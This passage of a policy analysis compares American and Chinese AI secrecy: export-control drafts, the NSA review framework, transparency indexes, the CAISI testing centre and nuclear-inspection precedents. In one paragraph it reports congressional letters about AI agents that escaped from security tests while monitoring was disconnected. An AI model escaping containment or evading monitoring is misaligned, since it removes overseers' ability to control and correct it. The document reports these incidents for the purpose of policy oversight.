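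The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He asked which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Developers outside the small group that saw the draft may not know the answers either, even though they are supposed to decide whether to volunteer.

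The review could plausibly work as a licence. The Commerce Department had just shown that it could cut off access to a model, so a developer thinking of skipping the review has to consider how the government might respond. The government can also apply pressure through federal contracts. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in early August large technology companies were offering ideas to keep those contracts going while the administration worked with them on secret safety measures. NSPM-11 also lets officials end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

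However, a developer that declines the review breaks no law, and the order sets no penalty. There appears to be no public case of a developer suffering for releasing a model after refusing to take part, or of the government using the framework to block a release. Without such cases, it is hard to tell whether companies take part because they have to or because they want the security help and the government's goodwill.

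A de facto licence would also leave developers with fewer protections than a formal one. Licensing rules normally state the criteria and allow an applicant to challenge the decision. A company that delays a model after an unfavourable private conversation with the NSA has no stated criteria and no formal decision to challenge. The NSA's review of cryptography papers in the 1980s was voluntary too, but an author who disagreed could publish and expect no further consequences.

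### China's list of controlled technologies

China controls technology exports through a catalogue that the commerce ministry has revised repeatedly since 2001. Companies may not export technologies it lists as prohibited, and they need a licence to export those it lists as restricted. They can export most other technology freely, but they must register the contracts. The catalogue's revisions have reflected China's industrial strengths and its disputes with other countries. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), officials added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok. The July 2025 edition, MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), added methods for making lithium-ion batteries.

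On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI. Six of the AI items would be prohibited exports and 17 restricted ones, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists their subjects in English. The proposed prohibitions include:

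- AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- models that companies offer as a service after training them on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in its data laws
- high-performance AI agents for sensitive government, defence and infrastructure systems

The restricted items include AI that helps find software flaws, some designs for AI chips and memory chips, and methods for making more than 10,000 AI chips work together. They also include agent technology above set performance levels. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) describes one such level as the ability to break a task into at least 20 linked steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps.

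### Which models would need a licence?

The most important item for frontier AI covers the core technology of large models. A model falls under it if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export

A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times tied these conditions to training on "important data", which Chinese regulators define as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Akin, ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat important data as a separate ground for control. Their reading is probably right, because the draft's exceptions for important data do not apply to the core-technology item. For instance, a developer can use important data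 if it makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several safety conditions. A model trained without any important data could still need a licence because of its size.

Core technology covers the finished weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it more efficiently. If the hypothetical Chinese laboratory's cheaper training method belonged to a model that met one of the conditions, it would therefore probably need an export licence even if no official had classified it.

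The compute condition currently has little effect. According to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by late October, a fifth of the threshold.

The parameter condition fits Chinese models better. Many of them use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which only a small part of a large model works on any one piece of text. This saves compute without reducing the total number of parameters. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could build one just below the threshold.

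The ranking condition would cover some of those smaller models. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but 荣 places it in the world's top ten. The draft does not name the ranking that counts. It refers to evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, on measures that include overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and how often people use the model. Different rankings often disagree, and one good result on a narrow measure might be enough to meet the condition. Because the test applies at the time of export, a model could stop needing a licence when newer models overtake it.

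### Registration, open releases and online access

Interim registration began the day the ministries published the draft and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters of any of the 40 technologies must register before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. They also have to register exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with an interim system like this, and thinks officials want better data before they settle the final list.

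Registration is not a licence, and companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. But the registration form records the recipient, the end user, the intended use and the technology's secrecy grade. Officials could use this information to find work they believe should be a state secret, including work whose owner never applied for classification.

The rule on foreign control follows the case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December, and the Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026 under their power to review foreign investment. Under the new rules, such a sale would count as a technology export even if the company had already moved abroad.

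The controls would not cover technology already made public through open release or academic papers. A new open release of restricted technology would qualify for an automatic licence. The commerce ministry says this would in practice let the export go ahead as soon as the company files. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, thinks it is unclear how this would work. The licence is available only for restricted items, so a company could not use it to publish a prohibited malicious-code system.

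The technology export rules would not cover online access, because the weights stay with the company. A foreign customer could therefore use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. Small versions that run on a phone or computer would also be exempt. Installing the full model abroad would count as an export, though a company that ran it on its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence.

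The official consultation closed on 15 November. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a state-media commentary published two days later, confirmed this and defended the draft as a routine revision. China does not appear to have published a final catalogue since. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December but possibly written earlier, still treats the list as a proposal. On that evidence, the registration duty remains in force, but the new licence requirements have not taken effect.

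### Did the July talks change what companies release?

Chinese officials held talks with AI companies in July 2026, about three months before the draft. The commerce ministry says it considered the views of major companies before it published the list, and cites the limited scope and the automatic licences as signs that it took industry's needs into account. Companies that give away their weights had an interest in an easy route for open releases and plausibly asked for one, but the ministry does not say which provisions came from them.

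The best evidence on later releases is a claim by China's state broadcaster. On 22 October, the week after the draft, one of its social media accounts said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, both leading developers, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) repeated the claim. The broadcaster had a reason to make the new system look painless, but the claim is specific and outsiders can easily check the releases. It indicates that registration did not stop the two companies from publishing.

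It does not show that the policy had no effect on timing. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the final rule, since technology that is already public would be exempt. More open releases in late 2026 or fewer in 2027 could therefore be a response to the draft, but they could equally result from competition, a shortage of chips or a decision to earn more from online access. A company that published less after July might have done so because of the talks, but the order of events could not prove it. Better evidence would be a planned release that the company dropped, together with a document or staff statement giving the reason.

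### One open-weight model under both sets of rules

Suppose a Chinese company and an American company have each trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters and want to publish the weights. Training each model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations and used no sensitive government data. Neither model is unusually good at hacking.

The Chinese model is over the two-trillion threshold, so its weights are on the proposed list even though its training compute is far below the compute threshold. The company should probably register before publishing. The ministries have not said outright that a free public release counts as licensing technology for use abroad, but the form has a question about exports made without a contract, and DeepSeek reportedly registered before its release. If the draft becomes final, the company will also need an automatic licence. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them without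 further permission, but the unpublished training code will still need a licence.

The American model faces no comparable threshold. American export rules generally do not apply to technology that anyone can obtain freely, and the government has rescinded its rule on model weights. The developer can ask the NSA whether the model is a covered frontier model, but it can also publish without asking.

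| What the company does | China, if the draft becomes final | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence | No standing licence requirement; voluntary review |
| Sells online access to foreign customers | No technology export licence | Usually no licence, but officials restricted access to two models in June 2026 |
| Runs unpublished weights in its own data centre abroad | Licence, possibly automatic | No general rule for weights, but limits on some countries and recipients |
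| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign cloud company | Licence | Same as above |
| Gives unpublished training code to a foreign partner | Licence | Same as above |

Suppose both models are very good at breaking into networks. In China, the model might fall under the restricted item on finding software flaws, which would still allow an automatic licence for open release. If it could also generate evasive malicious code that met the prohibited item's thresholds, the company could not legally export that technology. Officials could also classify the model, since nobody has published it yet.

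In the United States, the NSA could designate the model as a covered frontier model, but that would not forbid publication. The Commerce Department could try to stop the release with an order like the one to Anthropic. The company would reply that the export rules don't cover published technology and that the order was a prior restraint. On Mark and Scher's reading of the First Amendment, the government would have a better chance of blocking the weights than a research paper, but only before the release. The review's period for trusted partners makes sense only if the company agrees to wait, because publication gives everyone the model at once.

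### Do these controls make AI safer or just harder to see?

Pre-release review can reduce danger if defenders use the time to fix flaws. A model that is good at attacking software can also find flaws for the software's owners to fix, and the order created a clearinghouse to coordinate that work among agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators. A few weeks of early access could let a bank or water company repair its systems before attackers have the same tool. The benefit is greatest for models that stay on the developer's servers, because the company can withdraw access if the tests go badly.

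A restriction such as the one in June can prevent misuse while it lasts, but it can also take the tool away from defenders and independent testers. Eighteen days is enough time to run more tests or add safeguards, but not to keep a capability from a determined rival. The public cannot judge whether the models were safer on 30 June than on 12 June without knowing what officials checked.

The Chinese draft is less convincing as protection against misuse, except for the malicious-code item. An attacker abroad could use a restricted model online without anyone needing a technology export licence. Open release gets an automatic licence even though it is the only irreversible step. These choices make more sense if the aim is to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. ChinaTalk also interprets most of the frontier-model rules as protection for intellectual property, and distinguishes them from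 items that mainly concern state security, such as cyber capabilities. Restricting a few of the items could even make other countries less safe. For example, Akin's list includes highly accurate systems for detecting AI-generated media, which people mostly use to guard against deception.

Both systems give officials information that the public does not get. The NSA learns what unreleased American models can do, and China's commerce ministry learns which companies are sending technology abroad and to whom. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the Chinese ministry's published answers require either government to release even yearly totals. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems for security reviews could attract attackers.

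The effect on openness could grow if licences become slow or uncertain. Selling online access is the simplest choice for a Chinese company under the draft because it needs no technology export licence, but it gives outsiders much less to examine than published weights do. Companies will have little reason to switch from publishing weights if officials grant automatic licences as promptly as they have promised, but they could stop publishing their largest models, even without being ordered to, if officials begin to question applications.

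The government has a reasonable case for keeping a cyber benchmark secret, because developers could train models to do well or badly on known tests, and the questions might show attackers which methods the NSA considers most dangerous. These reasons do not justify withholding the American framework, which the government has not classified. Officials could publish the procedure, the rights of companies that decline, and the names of covered models after their release, while keeping the test questions and the threshold secret. Outsiders could then check whether the review was as voluntary as described in the order.

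## How much of each country's AI work can outsiders see?

Outsiders can investigate American AI companies and agencies more easily than Chinese ones, because American courts, legislators and journalists can press for answers. But outsiders can examine China's leading models more closely than American ones, because Chinese companies let anyone download many of them. These advantages don't help much when the work is classified.

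### How does hidden work come to light?

Lawsuits reveal a lot about AI work in the United States. Anthropic's court filings in its cases against the Pentagon include its account of private contract talks, and The Intercept had to sue to get records on military AI contracts. But judges can examine classified evidence in private, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case, which sometimes ends the case. Chinese courts hear cases involving state secrets in private, and no Chinese lawsuit appears to have exposed a government AI project.

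American legislators can ask questions in public as well as in classified briefings. In August 2026, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about the agents that had escaped from a security test, and 22 wrote to Anthropic about a similar incident. Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* notes that they cited an earlier Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during OpenAI's tests. The letters could not compel an answer, because that takes a subpoena, and the majority party controls subpoenas. China's constitution allows its legislature to question ministries, but the legislature does not appear to have held a public inquiry into any AI laboratory or military AI program.

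Both countries let people request government records. The US Freedom of Information Act covers only federal agencies, so people can't use it to get a company's internal documents unless an agency holds copies. China's rules on open government information, which date from 2008, require officials to refuse requests for state secrets and for information that could endanger national security, economic security or social stability. No request under these rules appears to have revealed secret AI work.

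American journalists often learn about secret decisions from officials who disagree with those decisions. Most of what the public knows about the US government's AI testing centre came out this way. News organisations in China work under party control, so secrets there usually come out through foreign media and leaked documents. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published internal papers from Xinjiang, including briefings from a police system that combined personal data to pick out people for investigation or detention. The system was a large state data program that the authorities had not meant outsiders to see, though it was not frontier AI.

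Insiders who speak out take serious risks in both countries. US law lets intelligence employees report wrongdoing to inspectors general and, under certain conditions, to the intelligence committees of Congress, but not to journalists. After Edward Snowden gave reporters NSA documents in 2013, prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. Employees of AI companies can speak more freely about unclassified work. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* mentions an Anthropic engineer who resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, after which President Trump made a series of policy changes. Contracts can discourage employees from speaking openly, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

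The institute also recommended that the three Chinese companies it graded set up and publicise whistleblower policies. Leaks do happen in China without such policies. In February 2024 an unknown person used the code-sharing site GitHub to post internal documents from i-Soon, a company that hacked foreign targets for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. No insider in either country appears to have exposed a secret program to train a frontier model.

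Outsiders can read procurement notices and research papers from both countries, but these mostly show what someone chose to release. Both governments leave classified contracts out of their public notices. The notices can still reveal a lot about ordinary military AI, as the CSET study of Chinese contracts showed.

Satellite images are the only channel that works without the country's cooperation. In 2021 researchers in the United States used commercial images to find more than 100 unannounced missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the desert of western China. Secret AI work is harder to identify this way than silos, which have a distinctive shape, because a data centre that trains a secret model looks like one that runs a shopping website.

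Power use could help distinguish them, but companies publish little about it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* lists ten companies that disclose nothing about the energy, carbon or water used to build their models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Analysts have to work from local records instead, and the United States has more of these. In 2025 an environmental law group photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, and could compare that number with the company's public permit application, which was for 15.

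In the United States, a leak often leads to a news story, and the story to a letter from Congress. A lawsuit may then produce the documents. A leak from China usually leads to no further disclosure there, because no court or legislator takes it up.

### What do the companies disclose?

Wan and colleagues published the latest transparency index to score companies from both countries in December 2025. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets a point for each one on which it has disclosed enough. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, chips and labour, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. One indicator is whether the company discloses the model's five largest government contracts.

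Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM 95, the highest score in the index's three years. The best-known American companies scored much lower, and the two Chinese companies scored slightly below most of them. The table shows these scores alongside the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for information sharing.

| Company | Transparency score, 2025 (out of 100) | Information-sharing grade, 2026 |
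|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | B+ |
| Google (graded as Google DeepMind) | 41 | B- |
| OpenAI | 35 | B- |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D- |
| Meta | 31 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D |
| xAI | 14 | D |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D |

The gap between the countries is small in the first column and large in the second, partly because the two projects measure different things. The institute's information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company has signed voluntary commitments, how it engages with safety regulation and whether it answered the institute's survey. A Chinese company could lose marks on these points without hiding anything about its technology. The grades are also judgements by a panel of seven experts.

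The transparency scores have their own weaknesses. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index and scored considerably higher than the other six, which included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic. Wan and colleagues compiled the information for those six. The scores are also old for a fast-moving field. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 among the models covered. The index also mainly covers each company's flagship model, so a company would lose hardly any points for keeping a second model secret.

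Chinese and American companies are open about different parts of their AI work. Chinese developers usually publish their models' weights, often with a technical paper on how they built the model. DeepSeek went further with R1 and submitted its paper to peer review at *Nature*, which published it in September 2025. The leading American companies don't release the weights of their best models, but they publish longer reports on safety tests, as well as safety frameworks that describe when they would hold a model back. None of the three Chinese companies that the Future of Life Institute graded had published such a framework.

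Outside testing is harder to compare. The institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, which includes outside testing, and failed Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. However, outsiders can test a Chinese model without the company's permission if they can download it. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, ran cyber tests on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Outsiders can test an unreleased American model only if the developer gives them access, which it can later withdraw.

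Chinese companies therefore explain less about the safety of their models, but give outsiders more ways to check it themselves. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) contrasts American companies, which keep even their older models closed, with China, which "apparently shares its best with everyone". However, a company could publish one model and keep a better one private.

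### Why do published weights reveal so little?

Someone who downloads a model can measure what it does, look for hidden behaviour and alter it. They cannot read off how the developer made it. A common estimate of the compute used in training is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the small pieces of text that the model learned from, and parameters are the numbers that work on each piece. The weights give the number of parameters. They do not give the number of tokens, so two models with identical structures could have used ten times different amounts of compute. If the hypothetical laboratory published its model, outsiders could discover that it was good at breaking into networks. They would not discover that it had cost a tenth of the usual amount to train.

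Training data are also hard to recover. Researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat passages it has memorised, which proves that those passages were in the data but does not identify the rest. A published model also leaves out failed experiments, any unpublished training code and whatever the company is working on next.

Open weights can make military use harder to see. A military normally has to get a closed model from the developer or a contractor, which leaves a contract and some people outside the government who know about it. But it can download an open-weight model, tune it on secret data and run it on its own network, and the developer may never find out. This is true of both the American and Chinese militaries, whether the model is American or Chinese.

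A developer with a military contract may not know much more than outsiders about how its system is used. According to the Future of Life Institute, when interviewers pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system. If he does not know, researchers who study the public version have little chance of finding out.

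### What happened to the US testing centre?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, is the main civilian body that tests models for the US government. Until 2026 it also published some of its results. In November 2025, for example, CAISI (2025) evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models.

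In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order on frontier models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report, cites people familiar with the matter and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials. The centre kept testing models internally. Officials had already made it take down an announcement of testing work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In April, the White House had removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after a few days in the job.

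The halt was not complete. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on an official American website. Officials may have allowed it because it was a joint project with Britain, or because publishing the abilities of a Chinese model has different political consequences. The public learned nothing new from it about the abilities of unreleased American models.

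Legislators and researchers then raised several questions about the centre:

- Why did it stop publishing? Congress began asking in August, according to the Associated Press.
- Does anyone act on its findings? Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre apparently tested one of Anthropic's models days before the June restrictions but had little influence on the decision. The safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list weaknesses that the British institute found, and none from the American centre.
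- Does it have enough money? It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, and estimates put the British institute's budget at six to eight times that. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* covers a House bill that would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the real need is closer to $100 million.
- Who does it answer to?

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. The centre also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

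The evidence for the new arrangement is limited because the arrangement is informal, the account of it rests on two anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. Nobody has shown that officials changed any of the centre's findings. But outsiders could not detect such a change while the centre's reports stay unpublished, so the halt in publication and the new reporting line are more worrying together than either would be alone.

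Security agencies have taken over some of the testing. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director helps set the classified standard for covered frontier models and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that research centres which already do secret work for the Pentagon check the assessments, which would give the government, but not the public, a second opinion. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes an August letter in which five Democratic senators sought more openness. They asked for an unclassified account of how the administration limits access to models, with a classified annex if necessary.

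China has no obvious counterpart to this dispute, because no Chinese government body appears to have regularly published detailed tests of unreleased Chinese models, the kind of information the American public lost. Chinese regulators require companies to assess and register public chatbots, but they publish the names of registered services, not the full test results.

### What could an inspector lawfully see?

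Nuclear inspections are the closest precedent for international AI inspections, and they give China and the United States a great deal of control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), except for the five states it recognises as having nuclear weapons. China and the United States are two of those five, and they accept some inspections voluntarily.

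Under an agreement in force since 1980, the United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible civilian nuclear facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. The Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, also requires the United States to declare more of its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places. Its text closely follows the standard protocol for states without nuclear weapons, except for an added clause, Article 1.b, which excludes any case in which inspectors would gain access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to locations or information associated with them.

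The United States alone decides what falls under this exclusion, and the IAEA cannot appeal. Even where the exclusion does not apply, American officials can protect sensitive information through managed access, which means letting inspectors in but covering equipment, removing papers or choosing the inspectors' route.

Under an inspection agreement in force since 1989, China gives the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of civilian facilities. The agency selects a few to inspect, and China can remove a facility from the list. China's Additional Protocol took effect in 2002, before that of any other recognised nuclear-weapon state, but it covers much less than the American one. It mainly requires China to report on nuclear trade and cooperation with states that do not have nuclear weapons, so it can help inspectors find a secret nuclear program in another country but not in China.

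Suppose both countries accepted AI inspections on these terms, and each hypothetical laboratory trained its model in an ordinary commercial data centre. An inspector could probably visit the American site if the US government had declared it. But if an intelligence agency then hired the laboratory to train a second model there, the government could exclude the part of the building used for that work, or perhaps the whole site. The inspector could visit the Chinese site only if China had listed it, and China would have a reason not to list it if officials had classified the training method.

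The nuclear terms are a poor guide to what a serious AI agreement would need, because they had a different purpose. Everyone already knew that both countries had nuclear weapons, so the inspections were mostly meant to reassure other states that they were not bearing the burden of inspection alone. An agreement to limit frontier training would have to cover the activities that the American clause excludes.

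States have accepted more outside inspection when they wanted to limit each other's weapons. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year from 2011 until the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020. They could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. Secrecy law did not prevent this, because both governments had decided the information was worth exchanging. An AI agreement could include similar terms, but inspectors would need a way to count something such as training runs, which are harder to count than warheads.

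### Is China the harder state to see into?

The US Defense Department has long taken this view of China's armed forces. Its 2024 report to Congress on the Chinese military estimated that China spends 40% to 90% more on defence than its public budget shows. The same argument can be made about AI, because Chinese law can make a private discovery secret without a contract, China publishes no regular count of the secrets it creates, and few people inside the country can challenge official secrecy in public.

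The public can generally see more of the AI work in the United States than in China, because courts, information requests, journalists and local permits all reveal more there. The difference between the legislatures is also clear. Congress receives reports on secret programs and can cut off their funding, although as few as eight members may know about the most sensitive ones. China's legislature has no comparable public record of oversight.

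The position is much weaker if the outsider is a rival government. American intelligence agencies have satellites, intercepted communications and human sources, and may know far more about Chinese AI than outside researchers do. China's agencies benefit from American openness as well as from spying, and many experts doubt that American laboratories could keep a well-resourced state out. The American government might therefore find it harder to deceive its own citizens but be easier for Beijing to observe. How much more an inspector could see in one country than in the other would depend on the agreement. Under terms like those for nuclear inspections, either state could keep its most important work off limits.

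Both countries classify the evidence that would settle this question, including the number and subjects of China's secret AI contracts, any entries on AI in its secrecy catalogues, and what each country's spies have learned about the other. One would expect a lack of public information about a Chinese program whether or not it exists.

### Is American frontier work at least as hidden?

Webster supports part of this argument by comparing closed American models with open Chinese ones. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice supports another part. Toh told the Associated Press that the US administration increasingly treats decisions about model safety as national security matters that need executive discretion and secrecy, when officials should explain them "in the public eye". Neither claims that the United States has a larger secret AI program than China.

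Together, their points make a reasonable case. The most capable models are American, so what American companies hide matters more. A company can use such a model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it. The U.S. government also spends heavily in secret, with more than $100 billion going to the National Intelligence Program and military intelligence combined in fiscal 2024. Several frontier companies already supply classified networks, and the framework for testing their models is unpublished.

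Anyone with enough hardware can examine the inner workings of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but outsiders can't do the same with a leading American model. However, because American channels for disclosure work, Americans know which companies signed the classified agreements, what the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic and that somebody told the testing centre to stop publishing. The long list of American secrecy disputes is partly evidence of openness, since a similar dispute in China might never become public.

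For legislators, Toh's concern is stronger than Webster's. Congress can hold hearings on a closed commercial model, but the senators who asked for an account of the June restrictions evidently did not understand the administration's policy. A rival government has the most reason to complain, since the United States can download and test China's best published models, while China can use the leading closed American models only through online services, if at all. The June order showed that officials can cut off even that access for foreigners. Inspectors in the United States would also have to deal with companies that wanted to protect valuable weights and methods as trade secrets, even where no national security exclusion applied.

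The spending figures are the weakest part of the case. They cover staff, satellites and much else, and no public breakdown gives the share for AI. Their size shows only that the government could easily afford a frontier training run, not that it has done one. The comparison of models is also incomplete, because Chinese companies or the army could have stronger models that they haven't released. If so, China's apparent openness extends only to the models it can share without much risk.

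### Does each state's secrecy feed the other's?

A third position is that comparing the two countries' secrecy misses how they affect each other. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), by Yao Xu and colleagues at China's Fudan University, comes closest to stating it. They write that states can see little of how widely their competitors use military AI, what limits they set and how far humans remain in control. When one country speeds up its military use of AI, others are therefore likely to adjust, which creates pressure to catch up. They also think the classified annex of the June 2026 national security memorandum makes it hard for outsiders to judge how American rules on autonomous weapons will change.

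Yao and colleagues base their argument on military use rather than secrecy law, and most of their examples are American, but the argument applies to both countries. A planner who cannot see what a rival is building has to risk either underestimating or overestimating it, and underestimating looks more dangerous. If the planner responds with a secret program, the rival faces the same choice with less information than before.

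The "missile gap" is a well-documented example. Around 1960, some American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and Soviet secrecy made this hard to disprove. By September 1961, American intelligence was using satellite photographs and estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for them. Soviet secrecy may have helped to start the American missile build-up, but the corrected estimate was not enough to stop it, and the United States went on to build about a thousand new missiles.

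This position is mainly about rival governments, and it explains their behaviour better than the other two do. A government has to persuade legislators to pay for a secret program, and an unseen foreign program is a convenient reason. The public has the least information to judge such a claim. Inspectors could break this cycle of secrecy if both sides let them see enough, but a national security exclusion would keep them out of the sites each side worries about.

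The five senators described a commercial version of the same feedback, arguing that a "black-box" American process for restricting models could push customers towards Chinese open-weight ones. In that case, American secrecy would encourage more Chinese openness, at least while Beijing sees an advantage in it. Webster thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance open releases against control, and that a serious enough cyber threat to its own interests could change its mind.

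There is little direct evidence for the feedback in AI. China proposed its export controls four months after the American restrictions on Mythos and Fable, but the timing does not prove that one caused the other, and Chinese officials had been revising the same catalogue for 25 years. Proof would require internal documents in which officials on one side justify a secret AI program by citing what they cannot see of the other side's work. Such documents would be among the most closely held in either government. American documents written in 2026 could stay classified until the end of 2051 or later, and Chinese officials could keep theirs secret for at least as long.
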